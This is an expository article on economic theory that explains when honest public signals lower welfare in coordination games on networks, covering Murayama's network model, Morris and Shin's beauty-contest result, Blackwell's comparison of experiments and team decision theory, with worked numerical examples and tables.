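# When public signals reduce welfare in coordination games on networks

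## What is a coordination game on a network, and what is a public signal?

A coordination game on a network models people who each want to act correctly given a quantity they do not know exactly, and also to act in line with certain other people. The network records who wants to match whom. Before acting, they may all hear a public signal, which is an announcement about the unknown quantity, such as a central bank's inflation forecast. The announcement is honest, somewhat inaccurate, and free. Each listener learns something from it about the quantity and about what the others will do. Yet it can leave some of them worse off than if there had been no announcement, and on some networks it lowers the sum of everyone's payoffs. Murayama (2026), in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, worked out when this happens. The paper builds on a model in which Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social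 Value of Public Information*, found a related harm among agents who are all alike.

Murayama's examples are firms and financial dealers. A firm sets its price to suit economy-wide costs or demand, but it also has to stay in line with the prices of its own suppliers and distributors. A dealer in an over-the-counter market, where securities change hands in private deals without a central exchange, wants her quotes to track the value of the asset and keep a steady distance from the quotes of the dealers she trades with. Each cares about a few partners and hardly at all about the market average. For public information, firms draw on central bank forecasts, and dealers draw on the results of the stress tests that regulators run on banks.

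### What the agents know

Each agent i receives two noisy signals of the unknown state, θ. Only she sees her private signal, x_i = θ + ε_i, while everyone sees the same public signal, y = θ + ε_y. The errors ε are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Private errors therefore differ from agent to agent, but the error in y affects Ann and Bob equally. Before seeing the signals, agents have a uniform prior over the whole real line, so they consider no value of θ more likely than another.

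The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error: τ_x for private signals, τ_y for the public one. What matters most below is the relative precision γ = τ_x/(τ_x + τ_y), the private share of the total. (Notation differs between papers. Morris and Shin write α and β for the public and the private precision. Below, α and β are only ever the strengths of two links in a small network, and r is a coordination motive common to all agents, as it is in Morris and Shin.)

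An agent who has seen both signals estimates the state by the rule

E_i[θ] = (1 − γ)y + γx_i.

The rule minimizes the expected squared error. If Ann puts weight w on y and 1 − w on x_i, the variance of her error is w²/τ_y + (1 − w)²/τ_x, which is smallest at w = τ_y/(τ_x + τ_y) = 1 − γ. If τ_x = 19 and τ_y = 1, then γ = 0.95, and her best estimate puts 5% of the weight on the public signal. With a private reading of 10 and a public reading of 20, she estimates the state at 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5. Using the public signal as well as the private one reduces the variance of her error only from 1/19 to 1/20, because the public signal is imprecise.

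Ann also has to guess what Bob has seen. His private signal, x_B, is the state plus an error that she expects to be zero, so her best guess of x_B is her estimate of the state, 10.5. She knows his public reading exactly, because she sees the same one. Although that reading of 20 is only weak evidence about θ, it is one of the two signals Bob has seen, so it can deserve far more than a 5% weight when Ann wants to match him.

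### What the agents want

After seeing the signals, every agent i chooses a number a_i, her action, which might be a price or a quote. Murayama gives her the payoff

u_i = −(1 − d_i)(a_i − θ)² − Σ_j g_ij(a_i − a_j)².

Payoffs are losses, so the best possible payoff is zero. The first term is the loss when an agent's action differs from the state. The sum is the loss when her action differs from other agents' actions, with one term for each agent j she cares about. The weight g_ij ≥ 0 is her coordination motive towards j, and d_i is the total of these weights over all j. The weights on the state and on the other agents add up to one, and Murayama assumes that d_i is below one, so every agent puts some weight on the state. Because the differences are squared, doubling a difference quadruples the loss from it.

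Suppose that Ann places weight 0.2 on matching Bob and cares about nobody else. The state is 10, she plays 11 and Bob plays 13. She loses 0.8 × 1² for missing the state and 0.2 × 2² for missing Bob, so her payoff is −1.6. If she had known both numbers, she would have played their weighted average, 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 13 = 10.6, for her best possible payoff of −1.44. The remaining loss comes entirely from the distance between Bob's action and the state, which she can't control. Because the two differ, she has to miss at least one of them.

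In practice she knows neither number and uses her best estimates:

a_i = (1 − d_i)E_i[θ] + Σ_j g_ij E_i[a_j].

### Who wants to match whom

The coordination motives form the interaction network, recorded in a table G whose entry g_ij is the strength of agent i's motive to match agent j. The network is directed, since i may want to match j without j wanting to match i, and weighted, since some motives are stronger than others. Agent j is a neighbour of i if g_ij is above zero.

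Murayama's smallest example has three people. Bob and Carol know each other well, and each wants to match the other with strength β. Ann is new and wants to match Bob with strength α, but neither he nor Carol wants to match her. Each row of the table lists one person's motives.

| | towards Ann | towards Bob | towards Carol | Out-degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 0 | α | 0 | α |
| **Bob** | 0 | 0 | β | β |
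| **Carol** | 0 | β | 0 | β |
| **In-degree** | 0 | α + β | β | |

An agent's out-degree, written d_i in the payoff formula, is the sum of her row and measures how much she cares about matching others. Her in-degree is the sum of her column and measures how much others care about matching her. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.95, Bob's out-degree is 0.95 and his in-degree is 1.15. The out-degree has to stay below one, but the in-degree has no upper limit because any number of people may want to match Bob.

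A network is regular if all agents have the same out-degree. Three agents in a ring, each of whom places weight 0.5 on the next one round, form a regular network even though no motive is returned. In an undirected network every motive is returned at equal strength, so that g_ij = g_ji and each agent's in-degree equals her out-degree. Such a network need not be regular: if one agent in the middle and two at the ends are joined by mutual motives of 0.4, the middle one has out-degree 0.8 and the others 0.4. Many models have both properties. Chitiva and Hernández (2026), in *Platform-Induced Coordination*, for instance, study social media users who each spread one common coordination motive evenly over all the other users. With n users and a motive r, that comes to r/(n − 1) on each. (Their users also differ in the action they would ideally take, a complication that Murayama's agents do not have.)

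Ann, Bob and Carol form an irregular, directed network. It is the smallest case of a core-periphery network, in which a few core agents want to match one another and the peripheral agents want to match the core, but the core agents don't want to match them. Bob and Carol are the core, and Ann is the periphery. Murayama gives over-the-counter markets as the typical real case, with a core of dealers who trade heavily among themselves and many smaller dealers on the periphery. Production networks also have hubs, but the hubs have few links to each other.

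### What counts as a solution

Ann's best action depends on what she expects Bob to do, Bob's depends on what he expects Carol to do, and Carol's depends on what she expects Bob to do. Game theorists handle this circularity with the concept of a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every piece of private information a player might have. In an equilibrium, each player's rule picks the best action for each piece of information, given what she then believes and the rules the others follow. *Static Games with Incomplete Information*, a textbook chapter from MIT OpenCourseWare, gives the example of a firm that may hire a worker of unknown ability. An able worker prefers to work, which gives the firm a payoff of 1, and a low-ability worker prefers to shirk, which gives it −1. If three workers in four are able, the firm's average payoff is ¾ − ¼ = ½ from hiring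 and 0 from not hiring. So the firm hires, able workers work, low-ability workers shirk, and nobody would gain by changing only their own rule.

Without a public signal, everyone plays her own private signal in equilibrium. If Bob plays x_B, Ann's best guess of both the state and his action is x_A, so she plays x_A. Her expected payoff is −(1 + d_A)/τ_x, which is about −0.063 when τ_x = 19 and d_A = 0.2. A public signal benefits her only if it raises her expected payoff above this level.

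With a public signal, Murayama looks for strategies of the form a_i = b_i y + (1 − b_i)x_i and finds exactly one equilibrium among linear strategies. An agent's weight b_i rises with her centrality, which measures the number and strength of the chains of coordination motives that start from her.

### Why free information cannot hurt a lone decision maker

The public signal cannot make someone who cares only about the state worse off, because she can ignore it and get what she got before. The statistician David Blackwell generalized this idea. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he defined an experiment as any observation whose outcome is random, with probabilities that depend on the true state. Any rule for turning outcomes into actions gives a person a list of expected losses, one for each possible state. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, every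 list she can attain with the second is also attainable with the first. Seeing x and y together is more informative than seeing x alone, because she can still use any rule that depends only on x. Blackwell also proved that one experiment is more informative than another whenever a person could imitate the second's outcomes by randomly scrambling the first's. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he showed that these two ways of comparing experiments are equivalent, even without the earlier proofs' restriction to finitely many outcomes.

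The argument assumes that nothing else changes when the information arrives, but other people who hear the same news may change what they do. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, gave a famous example that concerns insurance and involves no wish to coordinate. Suppose one farmer harvests 144 bushels of corn in a wet year and 16 in a dry year, and another harvests the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and each farmer values c bushels at √c. Without sharing, each has an expected value of (12 + 4)/2 = 8. If they agree beforehand to split the corn equally, each is sure of 80 bushels, worth 8.94. But if a forecaster will announce the weather before they can agree, the farmer with the good harvest coming will have no reason to share, so before the announcement each farmer's expected value is again 8. Hirshleifer observed that risk-averse people in this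 position would pay the forecaster to keep quiet.

Hirshleifer noted that the harm disappears if people have already traded when the announcement comes, and that in an economy with production, the gain from better-directed investment must be weighed against it. The harm can also spread beyond two people. *On the Social Cost of Transparency in Monetary Economies* (Andolfatto, 2009) describes a chain of traders in which each gives up goods in exchange for a claim that the next will accept. The claim's value depends on one uncertain harvest. If bad news about the harvest becomes public, the last trader refuses the claim. The trader before her expects this and refuses too, and so on back to the first, so nobody trades. Before the news arrived, all of them would have preferred that it stay secret.

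The coordination game contains no trade and no insurance, so any harm from a public signal must come through the players' actions. Suppose, with γ = 0.95 and β = 0.95, that Bob plays his best estimate of the state, which puts 5% on y. Carol guesses his private signal from her own estimate, so her best guess of his action puts 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75% on y. She cares almost only about matching Bob, so her best reply puts about 9.5% on y, almost twice the weight in the best estimate of the state. Bob can reason about Carol in the same way, which raises his weight on y in turn. Ann can ignore y, but she cannot make Bob ignore it, and her payoff depends on how far his action is from the state. Her old strategy may therefore earn her less than it did without the public signal.

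Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected to the usual method of solving one game without the information, solving another with it, and comparing the results. He instead embeds both situations in a single larger game. In that game, a player whose information improves while everyone else's stays the same cannot be worse off in equilibrium, just as a lone decision maker cannot be made worse off by learning more. A public signal reaches Bob and Carol at the same time as Ann, so this guarantee does not extend to her.

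## Can more information hurt a team that shares one goal?

Ann's loss could arise because several people hear the same news at once, or because each of them looks after her own payoff. To separate the two causes, suppose that everybody has the same payoff. Economists call such a group a team if its members hold different information and act separately. *Economic Theory of Teams* (Marschak and Radner, 1972) sets out the theory. A team can still go wrong, because its members cannot see each other's signals when they act. However, more information does not lower its expected payoff if the members follow the best joint rule.

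### Why the best joint rule cannot lose

A joint rule gives each team member a strategy in which her action may depend only on the signals she sees. The value of a team's information is the highest expected payoff that any joint rule can achieve with it.

Suppose some members receive extra signals, free of charge, and keep their old ones. Each member can still follow her part of the joint rule that was best before, since that part depends only on her old signals. The new signals change neither the state nor the old signals, so the rule earns the same expected payoff as before. The team can therefore do at least as well as it did, and it may do better with a rule that uses the new signals. This holds for any form of the payoff, whether the extra signals are public or private.

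This extends Blackwell's argument from a single decision maker to a team, where the joint rule covers both Ann and Bob.

*On the Role of Chance Moves and Information in Two-Person Games* (Dreef and Borm, 2003) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Chance picks one of two tables with equal probability. One player chooses the row and the other chooses the column. The original game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss, but the paper also considers the case where one player tries to lose. Both players then want the highest number in the table.

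| | Table 1, left | Table 1, right | Table 2, left | Table 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

If neither player knows which table chance has picked, the best they can do is play top and left, for an average of (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5. If only the row player knows, the column player plays left and the row player plays top in table 1 and bottom in table 2, which raises the average to 4.5. If only the column player knows, the row player plays top and the column player picks the 5 in either table, so the average is 5. Telling both players also gives 5. Dreef and Borm proved that in every game of this kind, telling a player the table cannot lower the common payoff.

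They assume, though, that the players find the best equilibrium. In the same tables, players who don't can earn less when they have more information. When neither player knows the table, top is better than bottom on average whatever the other player does, and left is better than right, so the only equilibrium is top and left, which is worth 3.5. When both know the table, there are more equilibria. In table 1, bottom and right gives 2, and a player who switches alone gets 0. In table 2, bottom and left gives 4, and a player who switches alone gets 2 or 0. A pair that plays these two equilibria averages 3, which is less than the 3.5 it earned when neither player knew the table.

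A public announcement can hurt even people with identical interests if it makes a poor equilibrium possible and they get stuck in it. Dreef and Borm assume that players reach the best equilibrium, arguing that its high payoff makes it a natural one to expect. That is plausible for two people who can look at the payoff tables together beforehand, but less so for a large group that has never discussed the game.

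### When separate good decisions add up to the best joint one

Some teams cannot get stuck in an equilibrium that is worse than the best joint rule. Radner (1962), in *Team Decision Problems*, studied person-by-person optimal rules, under which no member could raise the expected payoff by changing only her own part. Since all members have the same payoff, such a rule is the same as a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Radner showed that if the payoff is a smooth, strictly concave function of the actions, a person-by-person optimal rule is also the best joint rule. Concave means that the payoff from the average of two lists of actions is never less than the average of their payoffs. A payoff built from squared losses, with positive weight on each, has this property.

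Suppose some joint rule B earned more than the current rule A, and let every member move a small fraction t of the way from her part of A to her part of B. By concavity, the expected payoff rises by at least t times the payoff difference between B and A, so its slope in that direction is positive. But for a smooth payoff, the slope of a joint move is the sum of the slopes of the members' separate moves, and these are all zero because no member can gain by moving alone. The joint slope is therefore zero, which contradicts the positive slope, so B cannot exist.

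*How Homogeneous Should a Team Be?* (Prat, 1998) shows why the payoff's smoothness matters, using a firm with two divisions that each make one component of a product. The number of finished products is the smaller of the two quantities, and each component costs less than half the price of the product. If both divisions produce nothing, neither can raise profit alone, because a component without its counterpart adds cost but no revenue. Together they could make a profit. The payoff is concave, but it has a kink where the two quantities are equal, and there the effect of changing both quantities is not always the sum of the effects of changing each alone.

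With squared losses there is no kink, so equilibrium and team optimum coincide. Extra information then cannot hurt the team, even if each member attends only to her own part. If all the random quantities are also normally distributed, there is a best rule in which each member's action is a linear function of her signals. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites this result, due to Radner, and a later proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that finding the best joint rule is NP-hard in general. For large teams without this structure, the best rule exists but may be impractical to compute.

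### Is it better to share an error or to make separate ones?

The theorem compares more information with less, so it doesn't determine whether a team should prefer a signal that everyone sees or an equally accurate one that each member sees separately. That choice depends on whether the members ought to act alike.

Take a team of two with the loss

L = (a_1 − θ)² + (a_2 − θ)² + k(a_1 − a_2)².

Both members want to be close to the state. The team also loses when they act differently if k is positive, and gains if k is negative. The example needs k above −½, because below that the members could gain without limit by moving apart. The state has a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1, and each signal has an independent error and a precision of 1. Without signals, both members play zero and the expected loss is 2.

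Suppose first that both members see one shared signal, y. The prior and the signal are equally precise, so the best estimate of the state is y/2, halfway between the prior mean and the signal, and the variance of its error is ½. Both members play y/2. Their actions never differ, so the k term is zero and the loss is ½ + ½ = 1. Differing on purpose would not help for any k above −½, even a negative one, because moving one member's action up by d and the other's down by d would add (2 + 4k)d² to the loss, which is positive.

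Now give each member her own signal, x_1 or x_2. A member's best action satisfies

(1 + k)a_i = E_i[θ] + kE_i[a_j].

Her estimate of the state is x_i/2, which is also her best guess of the other's signal. If both play b times their own signal, the condition becomes (1 + k)b = ½ + kb/2, so b = 1/(2 + k). Each member's expected squared distance from the state is (1 − b)² + b², and the expected squared distance between the two actions is 2b². The total is

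2(1 − b)² + 2b² + 2kb² = 2(1 − b) = 2(1 + k)/(2 + k).

This is below 1 when k is negative and above 1 when k is positive. The table also gives the loss when each member has both her private signal and the shared one, which is 2(1 + k)/(3 + 2k).

| k | One shared signal | Two independent signals | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (should match) | 1 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| 0 (no interaction) | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
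| −0.4 (should differ) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

When the members should match, they do better with a shared error, because it moves both actions by the same amount and leaves no gap between them. With separate errors, each member puts less weight on her signal to limit the gap. At k = 1 that weight is 1/3, although her best estimate of the state would use ½. As k grows, the weight shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches 2, its value without signals. When the members should differ, separate errors produce some of the desired difference on their own. At k = −0.4 each member puts a weight of 0.625 on her signal, which is more than its accuracy alone would justify.

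A team that needs to match will even accept a less precise signal to share it. If the shared signal has precision p, the loss is 2/(1 + p). This equals the loss from two independent signals of precision 1 when p = 1/(1 + k). At k = 1, one shared signal of half the precision is as good as the two private ones.

The last column agrees with the theorem because the team does better in every row with both kinds of signal than with either alone. At k = 1, the best rule is a_i = 0.2x_i + 0.4y. It gives the public signal twice the weight of the private one, although the two are equally precise and the best estimate of the state would put 1/3 on each. Bob and Carol also put more weight on the public signal than its precision alone would justify. This extra weight helps a team that needs to match, so it cannot fully explain Ann's loss.

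Errors can also be partly shared. If the two members' errors have correlation ρ, the loss is 2(1 + k(1 − ρ))/(2 + k(1 − ρ)). As ρ rises, the loss falls when k is positive and rises when k is negative. At k = −0.4, the loss is smallest, at 1/3, when the errors are exact opposites. Recent work starts from this wider choice of how errors are correlated. Murayama reports that Miyashita and Ui (2025) developed a numerical method using semidefinite programming, a kind of optimization over matrices, to find the best information structure in games with quadratic payoffs and normal signals, including games whose players have different goals.

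### Shared and diverse knowledge in organizations

Crémer (1990) used a team much like this one to ask whether members of an organization should share their knowledge or hold diverse knowledge. The payoff was quadratic, the state was normally distributed, and the members' errors were either identical or uncorrelated. Prat (1996), in *Shared Knowledge vs Diversified Knowledge in Teams*, found that a team with a symmetric payoff, quadratic or not, should share knowledge if the payoff is supermodular and diversify if it is submodular. For smooth payoffs, supermodular means that raising one member's action never reduces the benefit of raising another's, and submodular means that it never increases that benefit. In the two-member team, the payoff is supermodular when k is above zero and submodular when k is below zero.

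For a team of two, the argument fits in a few lines. Suppose that the members have different signals, and that in some state of the world one of them plays a high action H and the other a low action L. If the payoff w is supermodular, then

w(H, H) + w(L, L) ≥ w(H, L) + w(L, H).

With a symmetric payoff, the two terms on the right are equal, so the mixed pair earns no more than the average of the two matched pairs in every state, and therefore in expectation. Hence, for at least one of the two members, the team would lose nothing if the other member copied both their signal and their rule. In the example with k = 1, copying one member reduces the loss from 1.33 to 1.11, and then adjusting the rule reduces it to 1.

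In his 1998 paper, Prat turned this into a theory of hiring. A manager fills a fixed number of jobs with people of various backgrounds, and people with the same background interpret a situation the same way and make the same errors. If the members' actions are complements (the supermodular case), then for any set of backgrounds and any distribution of the state, at least one optimal team consists entirely of people with one background. A manager with 20 jobs to fill and four backgrounds to choose from therefore needs to compare only four teams.

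The case for diversity needs more assumptions. The payoff must be concave, because a team that likes risk might want everyone to gamble on the same reading. At least two backgrounds must also tie for best when the manager can hire only one kind, because otherwise one background might be so much better that mixing would be wasteful. Prat gives the example of two researchers who divide their time between two fields, only one of which is promising. Returns to time spent in a field diminish, so if one researcher wrongly favours a field, it is better if the other doesn't. Two researchers trained at different universities, whose errors are unrelated, are then at least as good as two from the same university.

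Prat also finds the pattern in armies, which train officers in a few schools to interpret events uniformly, and in university departments, which avoid hiring their own graduates. These examples illustrate the pattern but don't test it. Armies have other reasons for uniform training, such as discipline, and the paper deliberately leaves out motives and incentives.

In an extension of the model, people can share an error even when they are assessing different things. For example, a multinational company may have offices in two countries where conditions are unrelated. If the offices' actions are complements, the company can still do best by staffing both with the same type of person. Each office assesses its own market, but both err in the same direction, which keeps their actions better aligned.

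A team's information therefore cannot be judged one member at a time. In the two-member example, each person is equally well informed about the state with a private or a shared signal, yet the team's loss differs. For this reason, Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, compare whole information structures. They point out that signals in a common-interest game inform players about the state and can also correlate their actions. They rank one structure above another if the highest payoff that players can reach in a solution of the game is at least as large under the first. This again assumes that the players find the best solution.

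### What changes when the goals differ

The theorem does not require identical payoffs. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, found a wider class of games in which information helps everyone. Suppose that, with the better information, one set of strategies gives every player their highest attainable expected payoff. Those strategies then form an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with coarser information gives any player more. A team always meets this condition because its members have identical payoffs.

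They also proved a partial converse. If a set of possible payoffs (a convex one with flat sides) forces a choice between one player's gain and another's, then there is a game with those payoffs in which some player prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. Knowing the possible payoffs is therefore not enough to rule out harm from information when players' interests conflict, though the result does not show that information does harm in every such game.

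Basar and Ho (1974), in *Informational Properties of the Nash Solutions of Two Stochastic Nonzero-Sum Games*, analyzed one model in which information does harm and one in which it does not. In the harmful case, a duopoly, both firms sell the same product and each has its own noisy estimate of demand. If one firm's estimate becomes more accurate, its expected profit rises and its rival's falls. The better-informed firm produces more when demand is strong, which lowers the price when the rival would have earned most.

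In their other model, two players try to cancel out a disturbance with the sum of their efforts, and each bears the cost of her own effort. Their payoffs differ, but better information for either player lowers the expected costs of both. If the players are otherwise alike, the information helps the uninformed partner more than the player who receives it, and the better-informed player ends up with the higher cost. Basar and Ho named this the "odd couple" effect, after Neil Simon's comedy. They solved both models by constructing an artificial team whose best joint rule is the equilibrium of the game. The same device appears below as a Bayesian potential. They warned that two such specific models do not support general conclusions.

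*The values of information in some nonzero sum games* (Levine and Ponssard, 1977) studies a game in which information can hurt the player who receives it. *Informational Aspects of a Class of Subjective Games of Incomplete Information* (Teneketzis and Castanon, 1987) restates the game in essentially the same form. Chance again picks one of two tables. In the version below, which satisfies their conditions, table 1 has probability 0.55. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

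| | Table 1, left | Table 1, right | Table 2, left | Table 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 6 | 4, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 6 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 4 | 0, 0 | 6, 0 | 4, 4 |

If neither player knows which table applies, top and left are the better choices on average whatever the other player does, and each player expects 0.55 × 6 + 0.45 × 3 = 4.65. Suppose the column player learns which table applies, and the row player knows that the column player has learned it. The column player then chooses left in table 1 and right in table 2, whatever the row player does. Top would give the row player nothing in table 2, so the row player switches to bottom. The column player gets 4 in either table and the row player expects 3.45, so both are worse off than when neither knew the table.

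| Who learns the table | Row player | Column player | Sum | Best sum for a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.65 | 4.65 | 9.30 | 9.30 |
| Column player, openly | 3.45 | 4.00 | 7.45 | 9.30 |
| Column player, secretly | 3.30 | 6.00 | 9.30 | 9.30 |
| Both players | 5.10 | 5.10 | 10.20 | 10.20 |

The column player loses because of how the row player responds to the column player's knowledge. In the secret case, if the row player suspects nothing and stays with top, the column player earns 6 in either table, so the knowledge itself is valuable. Neyman's guarantee does not cover the open case, because there the row player has learned something too. Public information is the best kind for the two players together in this game, so differing goals alone do not make an announcement harmful.

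The last column assumes that both players want to maximize the sum of their payoffs. If only the column player knows the table, they can still play top and left and get 9.30. The figure is never lower than when neither player knows the table, as the theorem implies.

Ann, Bob and Carol, whom Murayama introduces as members of a team, have different payoffs, so they are a team only in the everyday sense. If they chose their rules together to maximize their total payoff (the efficient use of information, which a later section takes up), the theorem would apply and a public signal could not lower that total. Instead, Bob considers only the state and Carol when he chooses how far to follow the signal, and ignores the harm to Ann.

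## How can public information do harm when all agents are alike?

Morris and Shin found that public information can do harm even without a network. Their agents form a very large population, share one payoff function, receive signals of the same quality, and want to match the population as a whole. If they knew the state exactly, they would all set their actions equal to it, and nobody could improve on that outcome. With noisy signals, a public announcement can move their actions further from the state on average. Whether that makes the group worse off depends on how one counts the losses from failing to match one another.

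### A contest with no overall winner

Each agent has the payoff

u_i = −(1 − r)(a_i − θ)² − r(L_i − L̄).

L_i is the average squared distance between agent i's action and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of L_i over the population. The coordination motive r lies between zero and one. An agent loses if she is further from the crowd than the typical agent, and gains if she is closer. Morris and Shin took the idea from Keynes, who compared investors to people entering a newspaper beauty contest, who win by guessing which faces the other entrants will choose.

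One agent's gain in this contest is another's loss. When Morris and Shin average the payoffs over the population, the terms in L_i and L̄ cancel, and only the distance from the state remains. They then divide by 1 − r and measure welfare as minus the mean squared error, the average of (a_i − θ)². This accuracy criterion ignores how far actions lie from one another.

The agents themselves do care about matching. A single agent in a large population cannot affect L̄, so her best action is

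a_i = (1 − r)E_i[θ] + rE_i[ā],

where ā is the average action. Suppose that everyone else puts weight b on the public signal and 1 − b on their private one. The private errors cancel in the average, which leaves ā = by + (1 − b)θ. The best reply to this puts a weight of 1 − γ + γrb on the public signal. In equilibrium that weight equals b, so

b = (1 − γ)/(1 − γr) = τ_y/(τ_y + (1 − r)τ_x).

An agent who cared only about the state would put weight τ_y/(τ_y + τ_x) on the public signal. Wanting to match others therefore changes her weights as if the precision of her private signal were multiplied by 1 − r.

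No agent is making a mistake. An agent's estimate of the state puts weight γ on her private signal and the rest on the public signal. Her guess of the average estimate puts γ² on her private signal, her guess of the average guess puts γ³ on it, and so on, with the private weight approaching zero. If τ_x = 1 and τ_y = 0.1, the public signal gets 9% of the weight in the first of these, 17% in the second and 25% in the third. The equilibrium action is a weighted average of the whole series, and a larger r shifts weight to the later terms. At r = 0.75, the public signal gets 29% of the weight in the equilibrium action.

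Morris and Shin used this series to argue that the game has no other equilibrium. Angeletos and Pavan (2006), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, noted that the proof has a gap, which a bound on the possible actions closes.

### When is a signal worse than none, and when is a better signal worse?

These are separate questions with separate answers. For a given weight b, the mean squared error is

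b²/τ_y + (1 − b)²/τ_x.

Plotted against b, this is a parabola with its lowest point at b = 1 − γ, the weight that the signal's precision warrants. At b = 0 agents ignore the signal, and the error is 1/τ_x, just as if there were no signal. Because a parabola is symmetric, the error returns to 1/τ_x at b = 2(1 − γ). A public signal is therefore worse than none exactly when agents give it more than twice the weight it warrants. In equilibrium they give it 1/(1 − γr) times that weight, so the condition is γr > ½, or

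τ_y/τ_x < 2r − 1.

Now suppose the signal exists and somebody can make it slightly more precise. Substituting the equilibrium weight gives a mean squared error of

(τ_y + (1 − r)²τ_x)/(τ_y + (1 − r)τ_x)².

Its derivative with respect to τ_y has the same sign as (2r − 1)(1 − r)τ_x − τ_y. A small improvement therefore does harm when

τ_y/τ_x < (2r − 1)(1 − r).

The improvement reduces the shared error, but it also makes agents rely more on a signal they already follow too closely. Below this second threshold, the extra reliance lowers welfare by more than the smaller error raises it. The threshold peaks at 1/8, when r = 0.75. Both kinds of harm require r to be greater than 1/2.

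The table gives the figures for r = 0.75 and τ_x = 1.

| Public precision τ_y | Most accurate weight | Equilibrium weight | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no signal) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 1.250 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 1.327 |
| 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.333 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.680 |

At τ_y = 0.1, the public signal raises the error from 1 to about 1.33. The shared error contributes 0.82 of this total, although agents put only 29% of the weight on the public signal. When τ_y is between 0.125 and 0.5, the signal is still worse than none, but making it more precise reduces the error. An official should therefore withhold the signal if possible and otherwise make it more precise. For the same reason, someone who can freely choose any precision up to some maximum should choose either zero or the maximum.

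The worst error grows with the coordination motive r. It equals 1/(4r(1 − r)τ_x), so when τ_x = 1 it is 1.33 at r = 0.75 and 5.26 at r = 0.95.

If agents had no private signals, they would all play y, and a more precise y would always raise welfare. More precise private signals also raise welfare for every r. Public information does harm only because agents neglect good private information. Morris and Shin therefore advised officials not to add noisy announcements when the private sector is already well informed. They mention that Australia moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials felt that the noisy monthly figures were making financial markets too volatile.

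### Is the harmful range realistic?

Many readers took the result as a warning against openness at central banks. Svensson (2006), in a comment subtitled *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*, accepted the model but disputed that reading. For a small improvement in public information to do harm, the variance of the public error has to be more than eight times that of a private one, even at the r most unfavourable to transparency, and more than 10⅔ times at r = 5/8 or r = 7/8. Central banks spend far more on collecting and analysing data than any private agent does, and Svensson cites evidence from Romer and Romer (2000) that the Federal Reserve's forecasts beat private ones. If the two kinds of signal are equally precise, having the public one is always better than having none, because 2r − 1 is below one.

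Svensson added that no real policy choice starts from an absence of public information. Once public information is at least an eighth as precise as an agent's private signal, making it more precise always raises welfare.

Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted these conclusions in their reply, but noted that a public signal may have to be nearly as precise as a private one to be better than none. The threshold is 2r − 1 times the private signal's precision, which is 90% of it at r = 0.95 and approaches 100% as r approaches one. Svensson's factor of eight applies to small improvements in precision and doesn't rule out harm when the choice is between releasing a report and withholding it. Morris, Shin and Tong concluded that whether a given signal is precise enough is an empirical question.

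Their other answer drops the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose that a mistaken conventional wisdom z affects everyone's private signal, so that x_i = θ + ½z + ½ε_i. A central bank observes two signals, θ + ωz and θ + ε_c, where z, ε_i and ε_c are independent with variance 1 and ω measures how strongly the conventional wisdom affects the bank's data. The bank can publish its best combination of the two, or only θ + ε_c, which is free of z. There are two agents and r = 0.5. At ω = 1, the combination has half the error variance of θ + ε_c, yet publishing it leaves agents with a mean squared error of 0.39 instead of 0.35, because it repeats part of the mistake already in their private signals.

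Svensson replied that ω = ½ is a more sensible benchmark, because that is what the bank would get by averaging many private signals. The combination then does better, with an error of 0.20. The example shows that more than precision matters when errors overlap, but its conclusion depends on the value of ω, which nobody has measured.

In *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, however, James and Lawler (2007) let the central bank use a policy instrument as well as make public announcements, and found that this considerably strengthened Morris and Shin's conclusion that public information can do harm.

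### What if losses from mismatch count?

A different objection concerns the welfare measure. Let S be the spread of actions, meaning the average squared distance between an agent's action and the population average. Then L_i equals (a_i − ā)² + S and L̄ equals 2S, so Morris and Shin's payoff is

−(1 − r)(a_i − θ)² − r(a_i − ā)² + rS.

The last term means that every agent benefits when the population's actions are more spread out. Since no single agent can change S, the term doesn't affect anyone's choice, but it does affect the total payoff. Removing the term or reversing its sign therefore leaves the equilibrium unchanged, but can change whether the public signal raises or lowers welfare. With the sign reversed, the payoff is the same as in the first section for a large population where every agent has out-degree r, spread evenly over all the others.

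The next table compares the three versions for r = 0.75, τ_x = 1 and τ_y = 0.1. Agents put a weight of 0.29 on the public signal in all three. Losses are per agent, before Morris and Shin's division by 1 − r.

| Term in S | Loss without the signal | Loss with it | Weight that would minimize the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +rS (Morris and Shin) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| −rS (payoff of the first section) | 1.75 | 1.10 | 0.41 |

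In the bottom row, agents respond too weakly to the public signal because each ignores that following it more closely would make her easier for others to match.

Angeletos and Pavan (2005), in *Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information*, traced the Morris and Shin result to this kind of side effect. Agents ignore how the average action and the spread of actions affect others, and these two effects exactly cancel the social benefit of matching.

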